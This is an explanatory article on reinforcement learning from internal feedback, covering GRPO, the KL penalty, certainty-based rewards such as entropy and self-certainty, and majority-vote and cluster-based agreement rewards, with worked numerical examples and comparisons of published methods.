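# Reinforcement Learning from Internal Feedback: Training Language Models on Rewards They Compute Themselves

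## What reinforcement learning from internal feedback is

Reinforcement learning from internal feedback (RLIF) is a family of methods for training large language models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, each answer receives a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward usually comes from human judges or an answer key, but RLIF computes it from the model's own output, without anyone supplying a correct answer. For example, the reward can measure how concentrated the model's word probabilities were, or how many of its answers to the same question agree. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, May 2025) gave the approach its name, and most of the work since then concerns mathematics and programming problems.

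### How reinforcement changes a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible responses to a prompt. Researchers call this distribution the policy and write it $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters.

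Each training step samples several responses, called rollouts, from the policy for a prompt such as a mathematics problem. A reward function scores each rollout, and an update to $\theta$ raises the probability of the tokens in high-scoring rollouts and lowers it in the others. The next step samples from the updated policy. Training never uses worked solutions from outside the model. The reward only shifts probability among responses that the model already produces with some frequency, so a correct solution that never appears in the samples cannot be rewarded.

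The usual algorithm in this literature is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second network of about the same size to predict how much reward a response should earn. GRPO does without that network and compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt. For $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

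$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

and every token in the rollout receives that same advantage. Suppose a model answers a problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Had only one of the eight been right, its advantage would have been +2.65. Dividing by the standard deviation thus gives extra weight to lopsided groups, a bias that the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) discusses and that some later variants of GRPO avoid by leaving the division out. When all eight rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

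Two devices keep the policy from moving too fast or too far. Clipping limits how much a single update can gain by changing a token's probability. The KL penalty works over the whole run. The software keeps a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and charges the current policy for its distance from that copy. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

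$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(o\mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o\mid q)}\right]$$

Here $q$ is the prompt and $o$ is a response. The divergence is the average, over responses sampled from the current policy, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each response has become since training began. It is zero when the two policies are identical and about 6.9 if training has made every typical response a thousand times more probable. A coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The DeepSeek team used $\beta = 0.04$ and 64 rollouts per question; Zhao and colleagues used 0.005 and 7 rollouts. With so small a coefficient, the penalty only weakly holds the policy near its starting point.

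### Rewards from people, from answer keys and from the model

GRPO works with any reward function, and RLIF differs from related methods in the reward it uses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge which responses they prefer, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to reproduce those judgments. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the reward model as then taking the place of the environment in which the language model trains.

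Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program. The program compares the model's final answer with a known correct one, or runs generated code against tests, and returns 1 or 0, which we can call a gold reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) traces the term RLVR to a training recipe named Tülu 3 and its popularity to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. The answer key stays fixed as the model changes, but gold rewards can still be wrong. In one audit the paper cites, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the key.

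An internal reward needs neither people nor a key. Certainty rewards use the model's token probabilities within one response. Agreement rewards compare several responses to the same prompt, most simply by paying each rollout that gives the group's most frequent answer. For either kind, Zhao and colleagues write the training objective as

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta(q)}\Big[\,u(q,o) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(o\mid q)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o\mid q)\big]\Big]$$

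where $u(q,o)$ is the internal score of response $o$ to prompt $q$. Put a gold reward in the place of $u$ and the result is the ordinary RLVR objective. Their method, Intuitor, is exactly this substitution. It runs GRPO as before, with a certainty score where the gold reward used to be.

Replacing the gold reward with an internal score changes what training can do. A gold reward rises only if the checker accepts more answers, whereas an internal score can rise while every answer stays wrong, since a model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of eight has reached perfect agreement. The scoring also changes during training, because each update alters the probabilities or votes from which the next rewards are computed. The advantage formula adds another difference. Gold rewards often tie, and a tied group causes no update. Certainty scores practically never tie, and dividing by the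 standard deviation removes the size of the gap between them, so a pair of rollouts scoring 20.00 and 20.01 gets the same advantages as a pair scoring 10 and 20. A certainty reward therefore updates the model on practically every prompt, including those on which the rollouts hardly differ. Gupta and Joshi remark that GRPO amplifies whatever its checker accepts, including mistakes, and in RLIF it amplifies whatever $u$ scores highly.

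### Why train without answers

The most immediate motive is cost. RLHF needs large numbers of human annotations. RLVR needs expert solutions for mathematics, and test suites and somewhere to run the code for programming. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add that hard new questions keep arriving faster than anyone could label them, and that a model might adapt to such questions as it receives them.

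Another motive is to extend training to more subjects. RLVR has stayed close to mathematics and code because many other subjects have no program that can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Internal rewards only partly solve this problem. A certainty score can be computed for any text, but voting requires final answers that software can match, and an essay or a legal opinion has no such answer.

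The most ambitious motive for RLIF is to be able to keep training models if they come to exceed human experts. People may then no longer be able to tell which answers are correct, and so could not supervise the training. Zhao and colleagues give this reason, as do He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*. The experiments in this literature do not test that situation. Researchers use problems with known answers, withhold the answers during training, and then use them to grade the results. This is the only practical way to find out whether the method works, but it means that the evidence comes from problems whose answers people can still check.

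### Origins and names

He et al. trace certainty rewards to earlier research on classifiers, programs that sort inputs such as images into a fixed set of classes. In 2004, Grandvalet and Bengio showed that unlabeled examples could make a classifier more accurate if training also minimized the entropy of its predictions, pushing each one toward a single class. The method assumes that examples come in clusters, so a good boundary between classes should run through the empty space between clusters, leaving few predictions in doubt. A related technique from 2013 trained a classifier on its own confident predictions, called pseudo-labels, as if they were true labels. Later work applied entropy minimization at test time, updating an already trained classifier on new data.

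For language models, the corresponding step began with self-consistency, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2022 as a way of answering questions without further training. The model samples many chains of reasoning and returns the answer that most of them reach. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) used the same idea to produce training data. They sampled 32 chains of reasoning per question from PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, kept every chain that ended in the most frequent answer, and fine-tuned the model on those chains. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 74.4% to 82.1%, with majority voting used for both figures. The method works because answers reached by a larger share of chains are more often right, which they checked on GSM8K's training questions. Internal rewards also depend on this link between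 agreement and correctness, and where it doesn't hold, the model is trained on wrong answers.

Fine-tuning of this sort collects its data once, from the starting model. Reinforcement learning draws new samples after each update, and it can make rejected responses less likely as well as chosen ones more likely. Experiments in *DeepSeekMath*, which used answer-based rewards, suggest that new samples might help. Training on them did about as well as training on a fixed set early on, and clearly better later. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a sibling of DeepSeek-R1, then showed that reinforcement learning could work directly on a base model, which has only been pretrained, without a stage of supervised examples first. It still relied on rule-based rewards, and the next step was to remove them.

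Two groups introduced methods of this kind in April 2025. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, presented Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization (EMPO), which groups rollouts by meaning and rewards each one according to the size of its group. They dropped the KL penalty. Zuo and colleagues presented Test-Time Reinforcement Learning (TTRL), which treats the most frequent answer as a pseudo-label. TTRL trains on the test questions without seeing their answers, while EMPO keeps training and test questions separate. The Intuitor paper followed in May with a certainty reward and the name RLIF. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, later credited EMPO as the first such method.

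Papers use different names for this kind of training and draw its boundaries differently. He et al. use "unsupervised RLVR" for a wider class that covers any reward obtained without human labels, including rewards from outside the model. In their tables, "RLIF" refers only to Intuitor's reward. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) groups EMPO, TTRL and several successors under "label-free RL". *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) uses "RLIF" broadly, for rewards drawn from a model's outputs or its probabilities. This meaning is more useful because agreement and certainty rewards raise the same question about where an improvement could come from.

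### Where internal rewards end

In most borderline cases, a method is RLIF if someone could compute its reward with only the prompts and the model. If the computation needs anything else that bears on whether the answer is right, the method is not RLIF.

The most deceptive case is a reward that uses the model's own probabilities and still depends on a label. In VeriFree, a method from Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, the model writes a chain of reasoning $z$ for a question $x$. The software then attaches the reference answer $y^*$ from the dataset and reads off the probability $\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)$ as the reward. No checker runs, and the number comes out of the model, so the method resembles a certainty reward. It is really a gold reward with one source of randomness averaged out. If only one answer string is correct, then sampling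 an answer after $z$ and paying 1 for a match earns, on average,

$$\sum_{y}\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)\,\mathbf{1}[y=y^*] = \pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)$$

which is the VeriFree reward. A model that is confidently wrong scores close to zero under it, whereas a certainty reward would pay that model handsomely. *RLPR* (2025) also builds its reward from probabilities and a reference answer, and falls on the same side of the line.

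Some methods reward a model by running code, checking a formal proof or testing a proposed integral numerically. He and colleagues count these as unsupervised because they need no human label for each problem. They are still not RLIF, since a compiler or proof checker can reject an answer to which the model gave high probability. Methods that reward a model for predicting the next piece of ordinary text are also outside RLIF, since the text supplies information the model lacks. He and colleagues expect these external rewards to scale further than internal ones, because a proof checker does not become less reliable as the model changes.

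Self-grading is harder to classify. In *Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation without External Supervision*, the model evaluates its own answers and trains on the resulting scores, which relies on evaluation being easier than generation. This passes the test above, but researchers tend to study it separately, and He and colleagues leave general "self-rewarding" methods out of their analysis. EMPO is also a slightly unclear case, because on free-form questions it may use a second, small language model to decide whether two responses mean the same thing. The EMPO paper argues that this second model does not determine which meaning is correct, which seems a fair defence.

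### Measuring a gain, and what sharpening means

Whether RLIF improves reasoning depends on the metric, and three metrics recur. Pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled response is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. Maj@k is the accuracy of the majority vote over $k$ responses, which is the most frequent answer even if fewer than half of the responses give it.

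Drawing exactly $k$ responses gives a noisy estimate of pass@k. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) therefore introduced a steadier procedure: draw a larger number $n$, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the probability that $k$ responses chosen at random from the $n$ are all incorrect. The measure has a weakness in mathematics, where a lucky guess counts as a success and a large $k$ allows many guesses. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, dealt with this by reading the chains of reasoning on some of the hardest problems.

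Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, define sharpening as any process that tilts a model toward the responses it already scores highest by some measure of its own certainty. They use the concept to explain how self-training can help even though it cannot create information that the model lacks, a limit that follows from the data-processing inequality in information theory. They argue that a model may hold knowledge that takes a lot of computation to extract. Computing the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most probable of all possible responses is computationally intractable in the worst case. If the most probable responses also tend to be correct, training can do that search in advance and make its results available in a single sample. They found some support for this condition in samples from one small model, Phi-3.5-Mini,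 on competition mathematics problems, where correct responses had noticeably higher probability than incorrect ones.

A test with two problems shows how sharpening changes the metrics. On problem A, the starting model gives the correct answer with probability 0.5 and two wrong answers with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2. On problem B, it gives the correct answer with probability 0.2 and two wrong answers with probabilities 0.6 and 0.2. Sharpening shifts probability toward the most frequent answer, which is correct on A but wrong on B.

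| | Correct on A | Correct on B | pass@1 | pass@8 | maj@k for large k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.5 | 0.2 | 35% | 91% | 50% |
| Partly sharpened | 0.8 | 0.1 | 45% | 78% | 50% |
| Fully sharpened | 1.0 | 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Pass@1 rises from 35% to 50%, but the model has not learned to solve anything new, and it has lost problem B, which it used to get right one time in five. The gain still helps a user who samples only once, because a single response is now as accurate as a majority vote over many samples. A gold reward would have pushed accuracy on both problems toward 100%, since correct answers to B do appear among the rollouts and an answer key would identify them.

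Even gold rewards may not teach a model new solutions. *DeepSeekMath* reported that reinforcement learning raised maj@k but left pass@k unchanged. Yue and colleagues found that RLVR-trained models had higher pass@k than their base models at $k=1$ but lower pass@k at large $k$. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at $k=128$. They concluded that RLVR, as then practised, made existing solutions easier to sample but did not add new ones.

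The doubt is stronger for internal rewards, because there is no answer key to identify a correct minority answer. If RLIF only sharpens the model's answers to each problem separately, pass@1 should approach the starting model's maj@k and stop there, while pass@k stays flat or falls. Zuo and colleagues therefore regarded the initial majority-vote accuracy as the natural ceiling, but reported that their trained models exceeded it. Sharpening each problem separately cannot explain that result. Perhaps training on one problem changes the answers to others, because all problems share one set of parameters. The central question about RLIF is whether this further effect is better reasoning, or whether the gains come from the model giving responses it could already produce, but more often and with answers that are easier to extract.

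## How a model's own outputs are turned into rewards

Whether RLIF can do more than sharpen a model depends partly on what its rewards measure. Each reward measures some property of the output other than correctness, in the hope that right answers have more of it than wrong ones. There are two kinds, certainty rewards and agreement rewards, which correspond to the "certainty-based" and "ensemble-based" rewards of He et al.

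### Entropy and self-certainty

Let $p_t(v)$ be the probability that the model gives to token $v$ at position $t$ of a response $o$ with $T$ tokens. The vocabulary $V$ has about 150,000 tokens in Qwen2.5, the family of open models that most of these papers train. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, point out that most certainty rewards are calculated by scoring how concentrated the probabilities are at each position and averaging those scores over the response.

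Entropy is the most familiar such function:

$$H(p_t) = -\sum_{v\in V} p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

It is zero when a single token has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, $\log|V|$ (about 11.9 for Qwen2.5), when every token is equally likely. Low entropy means high certainty, so the reward is the negative of the average:

$$r_{\text{entropy}}(q,o) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)$$

Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, train on this reward in a method called RENT.

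Self-certainty, the reward in Intuitor, measures how far $p_t$ lies from the uniform distribution $U$, which gives every token the same probability:

$$r_{\text{self-certainty}}(q,o) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p_t), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p_t) = -\log|V| - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v\in V}\log p_t(v)$$

The score is zero for a uniform distribution and grows without limit as any token's probability approaches zero. Jin and colleagues print this expansion with both signs reversed, which would make the score fall as the model became more certain.

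Entropy can also be written in terms of a KL divergence, since $\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,U) = \log|V| - H(p_t)$. The two rewards therefore compare the same pair of distributions and differ only in the order of the arguments. This order determines how much each token counts. Entropy weights each token's log-probability by the token's own probability, so unlikely tokens contribute little, whereas self-certainty weights all tokens equally.

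The rewards can disagree even with a vocabulary of four tokens. Suppose the model's distribution is peaked at one position, with probabilities (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), and split at another, with probabilities (0.5, 0.4998, 0.0001, 0.0001).

| | Peaked | Split | More certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.17 | 0.70 | Peaked |
| Self-certainty | 2.08 | 3.57 | Split |
| Gap between the two likeliest tokens | 0.96 | 0.0002 | Peaked |

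Most people would say the model is nearly sure of its next token in the peaked case and undecided between two tokens in the split case. Entropy is lower in the peaked case, which matches that judgment, but self-certainty is higher in the split case because of the two tokens at 0.0001. Each of these adds less than a thousandth ($0.0001 \times 9.21$) to the entropy but 2.3 ($\tfrac14 \times 9.21$) to the self-certainty.

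Unlikely tokens have an even larger effect with a real vocabulary. In the experiments of Jin and colleagues, self-certainty was about 23.8 near the start of training. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, that score implies a geometric mean token probability of about $3\times10^{-16}$. Tokens that improbable would practically never appear in a rollout, but they make up most of the vocabulary, so a self-certainty reward mainly measures how improbable the model makes them.

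Prabhudesai and colleagues describe this difference by calling Intuitor "mode-seeking" and RENT "mode-covering", which may mislead. Those terms describe the results of fitting one distribution to another by minimizing a KL divergence. Training here increases the divergence instead, and in the example Intuitor's reward, self-certainty, is the one that tolerates two modes.

The case for using self-certainty despite this quirk comes from an earlier task, best-of-N selection, in which a program samples $N$ responses from a fixed model and keeps the one with the highest score. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, compared several measures on LiveBench-Math, a set of problems released after the model they used, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They drew 64 responses per problem and selected by self-certainty, entropy, average log-probability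 and the sum of squared token probabilities, among others. Self-certainty kept improving as $N$ rose to 32 and 64, while the other measures levelled off or declined after 16. The other measures also favored longer responses. On competition problems from the MATH dataset, average log-probability gave high scores to responses with no answer, many of which had become repetitive.

One possible explanation is that when a model splits its probability between two tokens, the choice often concerns only wording. A split between "so" and "thus" raises entropy even when the mathematics is the same either way, but it has little effect on self-certainty. The paper does not test this explanation. Its results also come from using scores to select among the responses of a fixed model, which shows only whether a score picks out that model's good responses. Training on a score changes the model to raise the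 score, which can happen without the responses improving.

### Log-probability and the length of a response

Entropy and self-certainty depend on the distribution at each position and not on the token the software then draws from it. A surprising token changes them only through the distributions that follow. The log-probability of the response, in contrast, depends on the drawn tokens themselves:

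$$\log \pi_\theta(o\mid q) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t(o_t)$$

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this sum as one of two rewards in its method, EM-RL. The other is the negative sum of the token entropies. The two are equal on average. With the peaked distribution above, 97 draws in 100 score −0.03 and the other three score −4.61, which averages to −0.17, the negative entropy. For a single response, log-probability is noisier because it uses one draw at each token position instead of an average over the vocabulary.

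Both of Agarwal and colleagues' rewards are sums, and each extra token lowers a sum of log-probabilities or leaves it unchanged, so short responses have an advantage. For example, a response of 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.2 has a sum of −20, while one of 400 tokens with an average of −0.1 has a sum of −40. The short response gets the higher reward, although the model was more certain per token, on average, in the long one. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang and colleagues divide the sum by the length and state that this is their change to the original formula. He and colleagues and Jin and colleagues also use the normalized form, so papers that report on "EM-RL" may be describing a different reward from the one Agarwal and colleagues used.

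Length still affects the score after dividing by it. Suppose the 100-token response ends by repeating itself for another 100 tokens, which the model predicts easily, at an average log-probability of −0.01. The sum falls slightly, from −20 to −21, but the average improves from −0.2 to about −0.1. Averaging therefore replaces an incentive to stop early with an incentive to add predictable padding. This fits Kang and colleagues' observation that averaged scores rose with length. They found that self-certainty largely avoided this problem when used for selection, which is one reason Zhao and colleagues chose it for Intuitor. In long training runs, however, length can become a problem with all of these rewards.

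### The probability of a whole response

Li, Skripkin and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Is All You Need*, arrived at a certainty reward by asking what majority voting does to a model. Voting favors the most common output, and so training on votes should raise the chance that two samples agree. For complete responses, the probability that two independent samples are identical is

$$\sum_{o}\pi_\theta(o\mid q)^2 = \mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\pi_\theta(o\mid q)\big]$$

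Reinforcement Learning via Self-Confidence (RLSC) maximizes the expected value of a reward equal to the response's own probability, $\prod_t p_t(o_t)$. This expected value equals the probability that two independently sampled responses are identical, which links the two families of internal rewards, those based on certainty in a single response and those based on agreement between responses.

Two solutions agree in this sense only if every token matches, which almost never happens, even when they reach the same answer. A vote compares only final answers, so it counts together all the solutions that reach the same one.

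The gradient of the sum is $2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi_\theta(o\mid q)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o\mid q)]$. (Li and colleagues omit the factor of 2, which only rescales the learning rate.) In practice they draw 16 responses per question, weight each by its probability under a frozen copy of the model, and raise the log-probability of each in proportion to its weight. No rollout has a negative advantage, unlike in GRPO. They also recommend adding a small constant $\alpha$, such as 0.1, to every weight:

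$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{o}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(o\mid q)+\alpha\big)\log\pi_\theta(o\mid q)$$

The constant may have a large effect. A response of 300 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, has a total probability of about $2\times10^{-7}$. Adding $\alpha = 0.1$ makes its weight about half a million times larger and gives all such responses practically the same weight. The loss then amounts to fine-tuning the model on its own samples, weighted equally. If those samples come from the same distribution that the loss is training, the constant contributes nothing to the expected gradient. Any systematic push toward confident responses would have to come from short or highly predictable ones, whose probability is comparable to $\alpha$. Li and colleagues report that the constant helped training but left a full test of it for later work, so it is unclear how much of RLSC's effect comes from the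 objective that motivates it.

He et al. note that the log-probability reward is the logarithm of this probability reward. That is true when the token log-probabilities are summed without normalization, and the two rewards then rank responses identically. They would still produce different updates under GRPO. For four rollouts with log-probabilities of −15, −20, −25 and −30, using the log-probabilities as rewards gives advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The most probable response is about 150 times as probable as the next, so using the probabilities gives +1.73, −0.57, −0.58 and −0.58, which reinforces only that response and penalizes the other three.

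### The gap between the two likeliest tokens

The remaining certainty score looks only at the answer. van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, take the $M$ tokens that make up the final answer and average the gap between the highest and second-highest probabilities:

$$c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{answer}}\Big[p_t^{(1)} - p_t^{(2)}\Big]$$

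Here $p_t^{(1)}$ and $p_t^{(2)}$ are the two largest probabilities at position $t$. The paper argues that the largest probability alone can mislead. Its example, a token at 0.6 with another at 0.55, is impossible because probabilities must sum to 1. But when the top token has a probability of 0.5, the second may have 0.49 or at most 0.01, and the gap between the two distinguishes these cases.

Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback (RLSF), uses the score less directly than the others do. It generates ten responses to each question, one from each of the ten most likely first tokens, always choosing the most likely token after that. To find the answer in each response, it appends "So the answer is", lets the model continue, and searches the response for the continuation. It then ranks the ten responses by $c$ and converts the ranking into pairs of preferred and rejected responses.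 A reward model trained on these pairs provides the reward for Proximal Policy Optimization, as in RLHF. Alternatively, Direct Preference Optimization trains the model on the pairs without a reward model, though van Niekerk and colleagues acknowledge that this is not strictly reinforcement learning. In both versions, the certainty scores come from the frozen starting model, so they do not change during training as Intuitor's do. Jin and colleagues used the gap as an ordinary reward, averaging it over the entire response and recomputing it as the model changed.

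Some evidence supports concentrating on the answer. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that confidence correlated most strongly with accuracy in the last few tokens of a response and only weakly in the early ones. RENT nevertheless averages over every token, so in a 500-token solution that ends in a five-token answer, the answer gets 1% of the weight.

The table collects the certainty rewards in their published forms. "Depends on the drawn token" refers to the score at a single position.

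| Reward | Method | Score of a response | Probabilities it needs | Depends on the drawn token | Normalized by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | Intuitor | $\frac1T\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(U\parallel p_t)$ | Whole vocabulary | No | Yes |
| Token entropy | RENT | $-\frac1T\sum_t H(p_t)$ | Whole vocabulary | No | Yes |
| Token entropy | EM-RL | $-\sum_t H(p_t)$ | Whole vocabulary | No | No |
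| Log-probability | EM-RL | $\sum_t \log p_t(o_t)$ | Drawn token | Yes | No |
| Log-probability | EM-RL, as modified in *No Free Lunch* | $\frac1T\sum_t \log p_t(o_t)$ | Drawn token | Yes | Yes |
| Response probability | RLSC | $\prod_t p_t(o_t)$ | Drawn token | Yes | No |
| Top-two gap | RLSF | $\frac1M\sum_{t\in\text{answer}}(p_t^{(1)}-p_t^{(2)})$ | Two likeliest tokens | No | Yes, over the answer |

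### From a certainty score to an update

A certainty score depends on the model's parameters, so training can raise it in two ways. It can make the model's distributions more concentrated along a given response, or it can make the model more often produce responses along which they are already concentrated. Reinforcement learning does only the second, because it treats each reward as a fixed number attached to a rollout.

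The product rule shows what this leaves out. For a score $r_\theta(o)$ that depends on the parameters,

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta}[r_\theta(o)] = \mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(o)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o\mid q)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(o)\big]$$

The first term on the right is the reinforcement learning update. For log-probability, the second term averages to zero, so the update follows the exact gradient. For token entropy, it does not. EM-FT, a separate method from Agarwal and colleagues, uses only that second term. It samples a response and differentiates its token entropies directly, with no rewards or advantages. EM-RL's two rewards have the same expected value, but their updates differ because the token-entropy version leaves out the second term. Agarwal and colleagues note that the two behave differently in training.

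EM-RL also replaces GRPO's advantage, using a related rule, RLOO, which subtracts from each reward the average reward of the other rollouts and does not divide by the standard deviation. RLOO still compares rollouts within a group, so a rollout can gain probability even when the model was not very certain while generating it, as long as the model was less certain while generating the others.

Several methods use entropy or confidence during training, for instance to adjust advantages or select training problems, but still reward correct answers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, classifies these as "entropy-assisted RLVR". This classification is sensible because, unlike RLIF, these methods use an answer key that can override the model's confidence.

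### Majority voting

Agreement rewards ignore token probabilities and look at what the model concluded. Zuo and colleagues' TTRL and a method from Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, called Self-Rewarded Training (SRT), both use a majority vote. A program extracts the final answer $a_i$ from each of $N$ rollouts, finds the most frequent answer, and compares every rollout with it:

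$$r_i = \mathbf{1}\big[a_i = a_{\text{maj}}\big], \qquad a_{\text{maj}} = \arg\max_{a}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[a_j = a]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Training then proceeds exactly as with a gold reward, but with $a_{\text{maj}}$ in place of the correct answer.

Suppose that eight rollouts for one problem give answer A five times, B twice and C once. The vote elects A. The five A rollouts have a reward of 1 and the other three a reward of 0, so the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.484. GRPO's advantages are

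$$\frac{1-0.625}{0.484}\approx +0.77 \text{ for each A rollout}, \qquad \frac{0-0.625}{0.484}\approx -1.29 \text{ for each B or C rollout}$$

The update makes every token in the A solutions more probable and every token in the B and C solutions less probable. The calculation never uses the true answer. If A is right, a gold reward would have produced the same advantages. If B is right, a gold reward would have given the two B rollouts +1.73 each and the other six −0.58, so the vote pushes both A and B in the wrong direction. It also pushes each wrongly rejected solution harder than each wrongly accepted one, because the minority has fewer rollouts and the advantages in a group must add up to zero. SRT uses RLOO, which gives advantages of +0.43 and −0.71 in this example, in the same ratio.

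If all eight rollouts give different answers, the sample code that Zuo and colleagues publish picks the first answer it encountered as the winner. This arbitrary choice gives one rollout an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven −0.38 each. Zhao and colleagues point out that "majority" strictly means more than half, and under that rule no answer would win here.

The implementations differ in details that affect the result. Zuo and colleagues sample 64 responses, use all of them in the vote, and train on 32. Shafayat and colleagues sample 32 and use all of them for both voting and training. They exclude responses without an extractable answer, so that a missing answer cannot win the vote, and they drop the prompt if no responses remain.

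A majority vote among a few rollouts may miss the model's most likely answer. If a model answers A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, B wins a vote of eight rollouts about 17% of the time and ties another 23%. With 64 rollouts, B wins only about 4% of the time. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this sampling error and treats it as a property of each prompt, since a prompt needs more rollouts when its top answers are close in probability. More rollouts reduce only this kind of error. If the model's most likely answer is wrong, a larger vote will select that answer more reliably.

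Voting also discards information. It gives the same rewards whether or not the three dissenting rollouts agree with each other, although an answer shared by two of them might be a serious alternative to A. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this criticism and supports it with a theorem that a vote-based reward can contain no more information about the true reward than the response itself does. The theorem is correct but weak, since it would also hold for other scores computed from the rollouts. The example of the three rollouts is better evidence that voting discards useful information.

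### Clusters, paraphrases and intermediate steps

EMPO, which rewards a rollout by the size of its cluster of equivalent answers, keeps some of the information that a majority vote loses. The reward is the cluster's share of the group:

$$r_i = \frac{|C(o_i)|}{N}$$

In the example above, the rewards are 0.625 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.125 for C. GRPO turns these into advantages of about +0.76, −1.07 and −1.68, so B is penalized less than C. If all eight answers differ, the rewards are equal and the advantages are zero, so the rewards don't change the model. This seems a better response to complete disagreement than choosing a winner at random. The average reward, 0.469, is the chance that two rollouts drawn at random from the group (with replacement) have the same answer. RLSC maximizes the same sum of squares, but over exact wordings instead of meanings.

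Zhang and colleagues, who devised EMPO, also filter questions by the entropy of the answer clusters. They discard questions whose answers are too scattered to be reliable and, to preserve diversity, those whose answers are already too uniform. Agarwal and colleagues also test a share-based reward as a baseline. They describe it as majority voting, but their formula sets each rollout's reward to the frequency of its answer.

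Some agreement rewards draw on more varied answers. Co-Reward, as He and colleagues present it, has the model answer both the original question and a paraphrase, and takes a vote on each. A response earns one point for each vote whose winner it matches. In the running example, if A also wins the paraphrase vote, A responses earn 2 and the rest earn 0. The advantages are the same as before, because GRPO removes the scale. The second vote changes the advantages only when it has a different winner. If B wins it, A and B responses earn one point each and have an advantage of +0.38, while the C response has −2.65. A mistake caused by a particular phrasing would therefore no longer earn more than every other answer, but a mistake the model makes under any phrasing still would.

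RLCCF, another method in He and colleagues' survey, combines votes from several models. Each model answers several times, and its votes count for more if its answers agree more often. This makes RLCCF a borderline case of RLIF, since the other models may contribute information that the model in training lacks.

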